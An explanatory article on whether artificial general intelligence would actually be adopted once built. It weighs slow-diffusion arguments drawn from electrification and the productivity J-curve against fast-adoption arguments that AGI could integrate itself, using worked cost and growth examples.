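# Would artificial general intelligence be used once it existed? Adoption and demand as limits on its effects

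## What it means for AGI to exist, to be released and to be used

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, and forecasters have used many surveys, prediction markets and statistical models to estimate when someone might succeed. Nearly all of these estimates are for when AGI could be built, and they leave open whether its developer would sell it, whether firms, governments and households would use it, what they would pay, and whether the law would let them. Most of the effects on jobs, incomes and growth that people hope for or fear from AGI depend on the answers.

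In a 2021 post on the online forum LessWrong, Matthew Barnett gave AI forecasters three reasons why he found it hard to see transformative AI arriving within fifty years. Most technologies, he argued, take decades to go from development to wide impact. He also thought people overestimate how general AI systems are, as researchers did in the 1950s and 1960s when they supposed that a machine able to win at chess would soon master much else. Finally, he expected regulation to slow AI, as he thought it had slowed nuclear power.

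Deployment lag affects only systems that already exist, and the same is largely true of regulation. A reader who summarised Barnett's post anticipated the objection that neither matters if the question is when someone will develop AGI. He replied that people can still intervene until the technology has wide effects, so the date of those effects is the relevant one for decisions. Two years later, Barnett had moved to medium timelines and no longer stood by some of what he had written about generality, but he still thought that people underrated regulation.

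### Three events under one name

Forecasters who give a year for AGI may mean different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. (Language models drafted most of the prose, and the researchers directed and checked the work.) "Capability existence" is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The researchers doubt that a controlled test could settle when this has happened, since benchmarks show performance on narrow tasks and broad abilities are harder to verify. "Operational deployment" is when the ability has become part of widely used products or ways of working. "Societal transformation" begins when AI has a measurable and significant effect on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations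 between states. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The middle stage includes two decisions by different people. A developer decides to make a system available for real work, which is deployment in the narrow sense. A person, firm or public body then decides to start using it, which is adoption. A developer can deploy a system that hardly anyone adopts, or use the system for its own work without selling it (internal deployment). Diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy, along with the resulting changes in organisation, law and habit.

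Which of these events matters depends on what one is worried about. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* (2023), a post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, contrasts two cases. A few expert-level systems in a single laboratory might be enough to design a biological weapon. Massive change to the whole economy would take many millions of such systems, probably with robot bodies. Adoption therefore matters for some of AGI's effects but not others.

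The 69-year gap between two forecasts in a 2023 survey of AI researchers does not measure how long AGI would take to be adopted. Katja Grace and colleagues asked the researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when the same would be true of every occupation. The median researcher gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second, which the survey called full automation of labour, by 2116. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, on both questions. Elsewhere in their report, Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to how the question was framed, which seems the better reading.

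### What the definitions already decide

The term AGI has never had a fixed meaning. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and are "usable in essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Definitions have multiplied since, and they differ in how much they settle in advance about whether AGI would be used.

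Some definitions of AGI consider ability alone. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty and compare its scores with those of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They expect a system that scores above the median on all ten to do well in many real settings. They treat speed separately, although they note that a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. They also say that such tests cannot replace workplace trials, which inform deployment decisions and predictions of economic impact. A system could therefore get the top score for every faculty and still be too slow or too expensive for anyone to want.

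OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This ties the definition more closely to the market, though Sarma and colleagues point out that it leaves unclear which tasks count and how many make up "most". It also sets no limit on price, so a system could qualify even if it cost $1,000 an hour to do an accountant's job perfectly.

Other definitions include some of the properties a buyer would care about. Gary Marcus's 2022 definition, reproduced in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Under this definition, a system that made too many mistakes to be trusted with real work would not be AGI. A 2023 paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, also includes deployment. According to *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean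 In The Lab Or In The Field?*, its forecast concerns human-level robots, including their bodies, that are available in mass quantities for less than $25 an hour and already deployed at scale. AGI in this sense would be used by definition, and doubts about deployment are instead part of the paper's estimate that such AGI is less than 1% likely by 2043.

Some definitions are based on an AI's effects. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* sets its threshold at a system capable enough to bring dramatic changes to the world. Two of its examples are an AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable and one that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. An AI could hardly have either effect without being used. A third example, an AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong aims, is defined by ability.

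*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) observes that much of the disagreement over whether AGI is near, or has already arrived, arises because people use different definitions without saying so. Different definitions explain only part of this disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition. But on whether AGI would be used, the choice of definition is the main problem, because a definition that includes low cost and wide deployment already assumes that it would be. Defining AGI by economically valuable work leaves the question mostly open, although the phrase "at least as well as people" implies some reliability, which matters below.

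### The diffusion gap

In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do 90% of those jobs and AI actually doing half of them. The gap includes the developer's release of the system, its spread through society, regulatory hurdles, and training for particular uses. He thinks it is as likely as not that the gap would last less than ten years.

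Under this definition, the gap closes once AI has taken over half of knowledge-work jobs, so many employers could still be holding out at that point. The gap is measured only from when AI can do 90% of these jobs, which leaves out earlier adoption of weaker systems. If AI that could do 60% of the jobs had already taken over 40%, adoption would already be close to half when AGI arrived. The definition excludes manual work. It also assumes that the gap eventually closes, which would not happen if customers wanted people in more than half of these jobs whatever the machines could do.

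### When a buyer would replace an hour of human work

*When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* lists ten ways in which a system might be ready or unready: cost, availability, quality, independence, speed, training, applicability to real settings, reliability, physical embodiment and adoption. The post roughly estimates how long cost could delay use. A human-level AGI would be a laboratory curiosity at $1,000 an hour and profoundly transformative at $1 an hour. In 2023, AI algorithms were doubling in efficiency about every nine months and chips gave about 27% more computation per dollar each year, so the cost of running a given level of AI fell roughly tenfold every two years. At that rate, the price would take six years to fall from $1,000 to $1, or longer if progress slowed or the first system cost more.

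Most of the other items on the list also come down to money once one takes the buyer's side. A system that needs a human supervisor costs more to run. One that has to learn the peculiar record-keeping of each hospital costs more to install, and one that fails in unusual circumstances costs something whenever it fails. These costs can go into one condition. A buyer replaces an hour of human work when

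running cost + integration cost per hour + expected loss from errors + human premium < wage

provided that the law allows it, the developer sells the system and the buyer has the money.

Each term is measured per hour of human work replaced, however long the machine takes to do that work. Running cost is what the buyer pays for the system and any supervision of it. Integration cost is the additional amount the buyer spends to fit the system into the buyer's work, spread over the hours of human work it will replace. The expected loss from errors is the chance that the system makes a mistake in that hour times the cost of the mistake, minus the expected cost of the person's own mistakes. The human premium is the extra a buyer would pay, or the quality it would give up, to have a person do the work. The wage stands for the full cost of employing that person.

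In this invented example, an insurer pays people $50 an hour to check claims. An AGI could do the checking for $5 an hour in running costs. Fitting it into the insurer's records and procedures would cost $200,000, or $10 an hour spread over 20,000 hours of checking. Each hour also carries a 0.5% chance of an extra mistake that costs $4,000, an expected loss of $20. Some customers prefer to deal with a person, and the insurer would pay $10 an hour to keep them happy. The total is $45 an hour, only $5 less than the wage, so the insurer replaces its checkers.

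| Case | Running cost | Integration | Expected loss from errors | Human premium | Total | Compared with the $50 wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $5 | $10 | $20 | $10 | $45 | $5 cheaper |
| System free to run | $0 | $10 | $20 | $10 | $40 | $10 cheaper |
| Chance of error halved | $5 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $35 | $15 cheaper |
| Only 5,000 hours to replace | $5 | $40 | $20 | $10 | $75 | $25 dearer |

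The insurer would save a further $5 an hour if the developer gave the system away, and a further $10 if the developer halved the chance of an error. This depends on the figures, and at $1,000 an hour the running cost would outweigh everything else. But running cost has been falling faster than the other terms, and once it is small, a further fall makes little difference and the other terms can easily decide whether the insurer adopts the system. If the chance of an extra mistake rose from one in 200 to one in 160, the insurer would be indifferent. If each mistake cost $40,000, the expected loss alone would be $200 an hour, and the replacement would not be worthwhile even if the system were free. A smaller insurer with 5,000 hours of checking would keep its people, since the same $200,000 then comes to $40 an hour; with these figures the system starts to pay at about 13,300 hours. One firm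 can therefore adopt a system that another rejects, even when its capability and price are the same for both.

If AGI does the work at least as well as people, it should make no more costly mistakes than they do, and the $20 error term should be zero. This seems right for an average claim in a job that falls within the definition, and it would bring the total down to $25. However, the insurer acts on how reliable it believes the system to be. In the discussion under his post, Barnett argued that people have vast informal evidence about how reliable other people are and very little about AI, so he expected most of them to be sceptical even where the machine was doing the better job. On this view, the error term would shrink as the system built up a track record, perhaps years after it had become reliable enough to justify the lower figure. The law may also add to the term if it holds the insurer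 liable for a machine's mistake in a way that it does not for a clerk's.

The condition applies only when an AGI replaces a paid worker. An AGI might also do work that nobody is now paid to do, and then there is no wage to compare with, only the buyer's willingness to pay (the most it would give for the result). Replacement can also lower the wage. If many employers replaced their checkers, those still looking for work might accept $40 an hour, and at that wage the insurer in the example would keep its checkers.

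The main views differ over which part of this condition would limit the use of AGI. People who expect adoption to take decades think that integration would stay expensive and that buyers' fear of errors would fade slowly. Those who expect AGI to spread within a few years think that the cost of integration would collapse because the system could do the integrating itself. Some economists argue that each further hour of machine work would be worth less as such work became plentiful, so the price buyers were willing to pay would fall towards the running cost. Others emphasize the human premium, which they expect to stay large in some trades however good the machines become.

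The remaining views concern the provisos. If AGI took away people's wages, they might lack the money to buy what it produced. Governments, professions or voters might forbid a replacement that every buyer wanted. The developer might also decline to sell the system and keep it for its own research. Such a developer pays the running cost, knows the system better than anyone and has no clients to reassure. The condition could therefore hold inside the company for years before outside buyers could consider the terms.

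## The view that adoption would take decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, is one of the most widely discussed cases for slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, even if it becomes far more advanced than it is now. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. In terms of the buyer's condition, they think integration cost and the expected loss from errors would fall only as fast as people and organisations learn, however quickly the running cost fell.

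### Four stages and their speed limits

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from a new technique to an economic effect into four stages. Invention is developing new methods that let AI do more. Innovation is building products that use those methods. The last two stages are adoption and diffusion, as defined earlier. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage.

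| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | Fitting a general model to a particular job; the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users' learning; safety |
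| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The slow part of innovation is learning from use. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Kapoor and Narayanan expect similarly slow progress wherever errors have serious consequences and the work is hard to simulate. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, and firms may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies. The learning may therefore have to happen separately in each sector, and for complex tasks in each firm.

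They accept that more general methods reduce this work in some fields. Large language models, for example, have made it fairly trivial to build a translation app. So by their account, better AI can shorten the second stage, at least where mistakes do little harm.

Their main evidence that safety concerns slow adoption is a list of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression, and none used modern methods such as transformers, the design behind large language models. Caution may not be the only reason newer methods had not spread. If complex models predict human behaviour hardly any better than simple ones, agencies had little to gain by switching.

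The second piece of evidence is a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital software. It had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made the tool look accurate in testing but did not help it predict new cases. An AGI that did the work as well as a person would not fail like this, but a hospital that had bought the sepsis tool because of such tests would have good reason to run a long trial of the next system.

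The last two stages are slow because people are slow to change what they do. Kapoor and Narayanan note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. They cite this to show that deployment is not the same as diffusion. However, they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users had previously needed to choose it from a menu, and the change to the product removed much of that barrier.

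### Why an announcement of AGI would change little

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, think that AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, would have neither an unmistakable arrival nor immediate effects. The bomb's explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the weapon affected the war and world politics at once. If a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, other businesses would still need useful products, trained staff, reorganised work and suitable laws before they could use it. Kapoor and Narayanan are "extremely skeptical" that firms could slot AI agents into workers' jobs without careful evaluation and integration.

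Part of their argument depends on how they read OpenAI's definition, under which AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They think whether AI meets this definition is a fact about the world rather than about a system. An AI cannot outperform medical researchers, for example, unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think it should not and will not do. On this reading, nobody could confirm that AGI existed until it was already in wide use, so its arrival could hardly be a shock. If AGI instead means a system able to do the work, it could exist long before anyone used it much, and whether its spread would be a shock is an open question.

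Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that as machines take over a task, its cost and value fall, and people move to tasks that machines do not yet do. They expect this to spread job losses out over time. The argument seems stronger for narrow tools than for AGI. If a person leaves claims checking because an AGI does it more cheaply, the same AGI may already be able to do their next job.

They are unsure whether AGI would raise growth much even in the long run, since the weakest sectors would hold back the rest. Annual growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3% and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. In 2025 they put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in AI models, but thought China lagged significantly in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. They consider these three areas more important to international rivalry than which country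 builds AGI first.

### Electric motors, adoption lags and the J-curve

The best-known historical evidence for a delay of decades is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, the gains from electricity did not appear in the productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts and belts, and the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little.

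The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and laid out the factory to suit the flow of production. This required new buildings, new ways of controlling the work, and different hiring and training, because workers now had more autonomy. The gains were delayed because firms in many industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment and then reorganise.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covered many more technologies and estimated how long after each one's invention countries adopted it. The lag was typically decades, though it varied widely, and it was shorter for newer technologies. This trend does not necessarily contradict Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that adoption is getting faster, because a technology can reach a country sooner without its firms making heavy use of it any sooner, and heavy use is what matters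 for productivity. An average over many countries is also a poor guide to the leading economies, because it includes poor countries that adopted technologies long after rich ones did.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why a new general-purpose technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Firms have to invest in new procedures, training and software, and national statisticians count the workers who do this but miss much of what they produce. Later, the investment raises output, and productivity looks better because much of that investment was never counted.

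Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. To reorganise around a new technology, it takes 10 of them off production for three years. Those 10 then return to production, and the new arrangement raises the output of all 100 workers by 20%.

| | Before | Years 1 to 3 | From year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced per year | $10 million | $9 million | $12 million |
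| Workers counted | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $120,000 |
| Investment that the statistics miss, per year | $0 | $1 million | $0 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% for three years and then jumps by a third. But the workers are no less productive during those three years, because the 10 who left production are making something of value. The firm gives up $3 million of goods over that period and then gains $2 million a year, so it breaks even halfway through the fifth year.

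The J-curve gives less support to the slow view than the dynamo does. It implies that productivity statistics could stay flat or fall while firms were adopting AGI quickly. The dip would be deeper if more firms reorganised at once. Narayanan measures the last stage by economic indicators, which would lag behind a rapid change, so a flat productivity figure a few years after AGI would be consistent with either slow or fast adoption.

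### Whether the delay carries over to a machine that runs itself

All of these lags come from technologies that people had to put to use. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the comparison with electricity for this reason. It argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools to act on the world with their own minds, whereas AI does the thinking itself. Taken to its limit, an argument from past continuity would imply that no change could ever be greater than those before it.

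The critic also rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with personal computers. They had conceded that 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years, against 20% for PCs within three, but argued that PCs were expensive and that the figures ignore how much people used each technology. The critic prefers a comparison with smartphones, search and social media, which took years to catch on. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan had already responded to a similar comparison, a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users much faster than Facebook or Instagram did. A social network is useful only once others have joined, so it grows more slowly at first. ChatGPT also apparently took another year to go from 100 million to 200 million. And people could start using Facebook without redesigning their employer's business, so its growth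 is weak evidence of how fast an insurer could replace its claims department.

The history of the dynamo is a problem for the argument that AGI would avoid slow adoption because it can operate itself. Electric motors also ran with little help once installed, yet factories took four decades to adopt a better layout, and a shortage of people who could run motors was not the main obstacle. To avoid a similar delay, AGI would have to work out how to reorganize the work and help make the changes, as those who expect rapid adoption think it would.

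Replacing a worker, however, differs from replacing a steam engine. Power was a small part of most factories' costs, so a cheaper source of it saved little until the factory was rebuilt around it. Wages are a large part of most firms' costs. The insurer in the earlier example saves $5 on every hour of claims checking by changing only who does the checking. Later reorganisation might bring much larger gains, as it did for factories, but the first step could be profitable on its own. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts blog post about Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, similarly suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas firms had to restructure jobs to fit earlier technologies.

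Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that such a replacement is not so simple, because someone must specify the work and check it. They predict that more and more human jobs will consist of these tasks. If they are right, supervision will be an ongoing cost that reduces the saving. The size of the reduction depends on how often the system needs checking, and an AGI as reliable as a clerk should eventually need no more checking than a clerk does.

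Even if AGI greatly sped up some stages of adoption, the others could still take years. Suppose, using invented figures, that building products takes four years, users' learning four, reorganising firms eight, and changing laws and norms another four, one after the other, for a total of 20 years. If AGI made the building and the reorganising ten times faster, the total would be 0.4 + 4 + 0.8 + 4 = 9.2 years. If it made both instantaneous, eight years would remain. Stages overlap in practice, so the true total would be lower, but anyone who expects wide use within two or three years needs a reason to think that AGI would also speed up how quickly people come to trust it and how quickly institutions change. Kapoor and Narayanan give air traffic control as an example of slow institutional change, since it still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the enormous costs of this have become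 apparent.

AGI could have large effects before every firm has reorganised around it. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules could adopt early and take business from the rest, as Uber did with taxis. A new insurer, for example, would have no old claims department to reorganise and could grow while older insurers were still deliberating. Kapoor and Narayanan expect law, liability and customers' caution to restrain such firms too. This seems right for hospitals and airlines, but less so for software or advertising, where mistakes do little harm and few rules apply.

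The starting point of those decades is also unclear, because firms are already changing how they work to suit weaker AI. An economy that needed 30 years to adapt and began in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have 25 years of adjustment left if AGI arrived in 2027, but only 7 if it arrived in 2045. This assumes that adapting to weaker systems also prepares firms for AGI, which is probably true of digital records and liability rules but less true of procedures that depend on a person checking everything the machine does. Someone can therefore accept that AI will take decades to spread and still expect a short delay after AGI, if AGI is far enough off.

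### Whether any capability would shorten the delay

Kapoor and Narayanan write that disappointment with a new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. They predict that AI's effects will be slow because of barriers outside AI systems, which they say improvements in capability will not overcome. Taken literally, this means that only the rapid spread of AI would count against their view, not any advance in its capabilities.

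They also call their thesis "almost tautological" for many readers and "a very weak claim". That claim is that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, after a long chain of causes in which people can intervene. Few of their critics would deny this, but it does not follow that the chain takes decades to complete. For that they rely on past general-purpose technologies, particularly electricity, computers and the internet. These three cases make decades a sensible first guess, but they cannot show what would happen with a technology that could do much of the adopting firm's own work.

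The strongest challenge to this view comes from software. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that general methods had "never been even close" to replacing the hand-built parts of AI products, citing social media recommender systems, which can need about a million lines of other code. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes this, on the grounds that some companies now write very little code by hand and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, wrote about 90% of its own code. If so, AI has greatly sped up product development in one industry. But software is also the easiest industry for AI developers to serve, because they use their own tools and can test most code immediately. This speed-up does not show that a hospital could reorganise any faster.

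The same critic thinks Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but objects to the word "normal". Adoption is slow because of how institutions work, and a slow transformation could still be unlike any before it. Another post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan described a future where chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. The post argues that such a system would be AGI or very close to it. Such a system is also a problem for the claim that organisations change at human speed. If executives defer to an AI on how to run the company, they may also defer to it on how to reorganise the company, and the remaining limit is how fast everyone else can carry out the plan.

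Scott Alexander, who also forecasts this delay and calls it the diffusion gap, argues in a response to the essay that much depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress speeds up sharply. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the systems, so better design cannot remove them. But in a note to the same piece, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. These statements are hard to reconcile, because self-improvement would not affect the thesis if no improvement in AI could remove the obstacles. They therefore seem to think some level of capability could shorten the delay, although they do not say what level or by how much.

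A better test could come from their plan to turn their benchmark project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into a warning system that detects when AI agents become capable enough to transform work in a particular field. They say that reaching such thresholds would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. If AI passed the threshold in a field and firms still had not adopted it five years later, that would be good evidence for their view. Rapid adoption in several fields where mistakes have serious consequences and important knowledge is unwritten would be good evidence against it.

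Radiology is sometimes cited as an early example of slow adoption. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Narayanan reports that the profession is now projected to grow for decades, and that this does not seem to be because of any identified ability in which radiologists beat AI. The case is only partial evidence about AGI, since reading scans is one part of a radiologist's job and an AGI would be able to do most of the others. But it does show that employers may keep people long after a machine matches them at the task that seemed to define their job.

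Thompson (2026) discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. In their reply in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan report that he accepts their view that effects on the labour market will be slow, but is much more worried about the use of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons. They agree that the speed limits do not protect against such misuse, because an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption. For those risks they rely instead on strengthening society's defences.

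## The view that AGI would spread quickly because it does the work of adoption itself

Some writers think AGI would let ordinary firms, not only attackers, skip most of the slow process of adoption, because the AGI would do the work of fitting itself into their operations.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes this view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, using a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes points out that skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy straight away, and argues that AGI could do whatever they do. A factory owner who buys a new machine has to learn how to run it and may have to rearrange the work around it, whereas an immigrant engineer takes an existing job, asks colleagues how they do things and learns the rest by working. If AGI is more like the engineer than the machine, the forty years that factories took to make good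 use of electricity are a poor guide to how quickly AGI would spread.

### What an AGI could do for its employer

Patel defines AGI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks firms could take on such a system more easily than a person, because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and immediately pick up what the firm's other AI workers had learned. It would also make hiring less risky. Employers are cautious because they cannot easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire costs a lot. Once one copy of an AGI had done a job well, the firm could start another and know what it was getting.

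Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point about the support that new technology needs. A company that adopts computers needs an IT department, cybersecurity experts and specialist software, and it may not want to hire all those people. An AGI could do their work. It could start connecting itself to a firm's records the day after the firm signed a contract with the AI company, and it could also plan how to train the staff who would work with it. Alexander expects AI to surpass the best human experts in most fields before human-level AI has finished spreading, so systems better at integration than any consultant might do much of the later work.

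An AGI that did its own integration would lower the integration cost in the buyer's condition, and small firms would gain most. The smaller insurer in the earlier example kept its claims checkers because integration came to $40 an hour. If the AGI cut the integration bill from $200,000 to $20,000, integration would come to $4 an hour and the total cost to $39, well below the $50 wage. The insurer would break even at about 1,300 hours of checking, less than one clerk's working year, instead of about 13,300.

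All of this depends on whether the AGI can learn on the job. Patel describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a system for it. Patel objects that the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so someone would have to repeat the training for the next laboratory. Every other small judgement in her job would also need its own training, whereas a person picks these things up from a few corrections.

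Patel thinks current systems lack this ability, that this explains their slow uptake, and that they may need another five to ten years to match people at it. He expects the ability to improve in stages. A system could therefore do most valuable work well, but only after costly preparation. Such a system would meet some definitions of AGI without being much like Byrnes's immigrant, and the case for its rapid adoption is much weaker.

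The immigrants in Byrnes's analogy also start businesses. If existing firms refused to hire an AGI, it could run a new company that sold to their customers, without any manager at those firms having to decide to use it. Some evidence suggests that skilled immigration leads to new firms. In 2016 the United States extended the time that foreign science and engineering graduates could work there after their studies. Kwon, Lee and Monras, in a study quoted in Noahpinion's *Roundup 86 unintended consequences*, found that the change brought more skilled immigrants to the areas most exposed to it, and that their arrival increased the creation of firms and the demand for skilled native workers.

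But those graduates could do this only because the law let them work. An AGI would need a person or company to own the new business, sign its contracts and answer for its mistakes. A new insurer run by AGI would also need a licence, capital and customers who trusted it.

### Why firms do not hire more remote workers

An AGI without a robot body may be more like a remote worker than an immigrant, because it too would reach the firm only through a screen. Firms can already hire people overseas to do online work, but this work makes up only a small share of economic output. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay, Tom Cunningham recalls that when he worked at OpenAI he used this fact to argue that artificial labour would be worth less than people supposed. He doubted that output would explode even if online labour became free. He now thinks that demand for online labour is low because of the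 quality of the labour on offer, since many people do well-paid jobs entirely over the internet.

Quality is probably only part of the explanation. A firm considering a contractor abroad also worries about differences in language and time zone, confidential records, and who pays if something goes wrong. An AGI would remove the language and time zone problems. It would make the confidentiality problem worse, because it can read every file in minutes only if the firm gives it access to every file, which few firms give a new employee.

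Copying an AGI could also spread its mistakes. A clerk who misreads a clause in a policy makes the mistake only in his own files, but if one copy of an AGI misread the clause, every copy might do the same, and the insurer could repeat the mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed. The insurer could test the system on old claims whose outcomes it knew and learn within days how often it erred on ordinary cases. It would take longer to find out whether claimants could learn to fool it, or which decisions would lead to lawsuits. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, performed worse in an outside evaluation than in Epic's own tests, which hospitals had relied on.

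An AGI that integrates itself should therefore be much cheaper to install, and it should be somewhat cheaper to show that it works. It does less to shorten the time people need to trust it, so that part of the case for slow adoption holds even if AGI does the building and reorganising.

### How a twenty-year lag could become a four-year delay

Cunningham argues that slow adoption would matter little if AGI made potential output (what the economy could produce using all the available AGI) grow fast enough. He defines AGI as a system that can do every task any person can do, including physical tasks through a robot. This is stricter than a definition that requires only most economically valuable work. He supposes that there are 100 million such systems at first, all in the United States, each equal to one worker, and that the number doubles every year.

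He puts these into a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula relating output to capital and labour, with a labour share of two-thirds. If labour doubles while capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59%. (The draft has a third, apparently by mistake.) People would invest some of the extra output in more capital, so Cunningham expects output to be roughly doubling every year soon. He also expects faster technological progress, since the number of researchers would grow by 100% a year instead of about 5%.

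Potential output would probably not double every year in the first few years, even if the number of AGIs did. The United States has about 165 million workers, so adding 100 million AGIs would bring the total to 265 million. The total would be 365 million a year later and about 3.4 billion after five years. That is 13 times the starting number, whereas five doublings would give 32 times. Better technology might make up the difference.

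Cunningham then supposes that actual output lags potential with a half-life of 20 years, which he considers a very conservative reading of Diego Comin's research on diffusion. If potential output stood still, half of the gap would close in 20 years, or about 3.4% of what remains each year. Suppose both start at 1 and potential doubles every year. After one year, potential is 2, the gap is 1, and adoption closes 3.4% of it, so actual output is 1.03. After two years, potential is 4 and actual output is 1.14. After five, potential is 32 and actual output is about 2.9, or 2.3 if adoption happens continuously instead of once a year.

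In continuous time, the ratio of actual to potential output settles at D/(D + H), where D is the time potential takes to double and H is the half-life. With D = 1 year and H = 20 years, the ratio is 1/21, or just under 5%. From then on, actual output doubles every year, as potential does. Potential takes log2(21), or about 4.4, years to grow 21-fold, so the economy produces what it could have produced about 4.4 years earlier. A half-life of 40 years would lengthen this delay by only about one year. If potential instead grew by 3% a year, a half-life of 20 years would mean a delay of about 21 years.

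The delay is short because the gap between potential and actual output becomes so large that closing even a small share of it adds a lot of output. In the fifth year alone, firms and households would have to find uses for more additional output than the whole economy produced at the start. Research on past technologies cannot show that they would manage this, because potential output grew by only a few per cent a year when those technologies spread.

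Suppose instead that adoption adds a fixed amount each year, because there are only so many managers, auditors and builders to make the changes. The table sets this amount at 10% of the starting economy, which is an invented figure. The last column keeps Cunningham's fixed share but assumes that people still have to do a tenth of the work and that this caps potential output at ten times its starting level.

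| Year | Potential output | Actual, closing 3.4% of the gap a year | Actual, adding 0.1 a year | Actual, closing 3.4% a year, with potential capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 1.2 | 1.14 |
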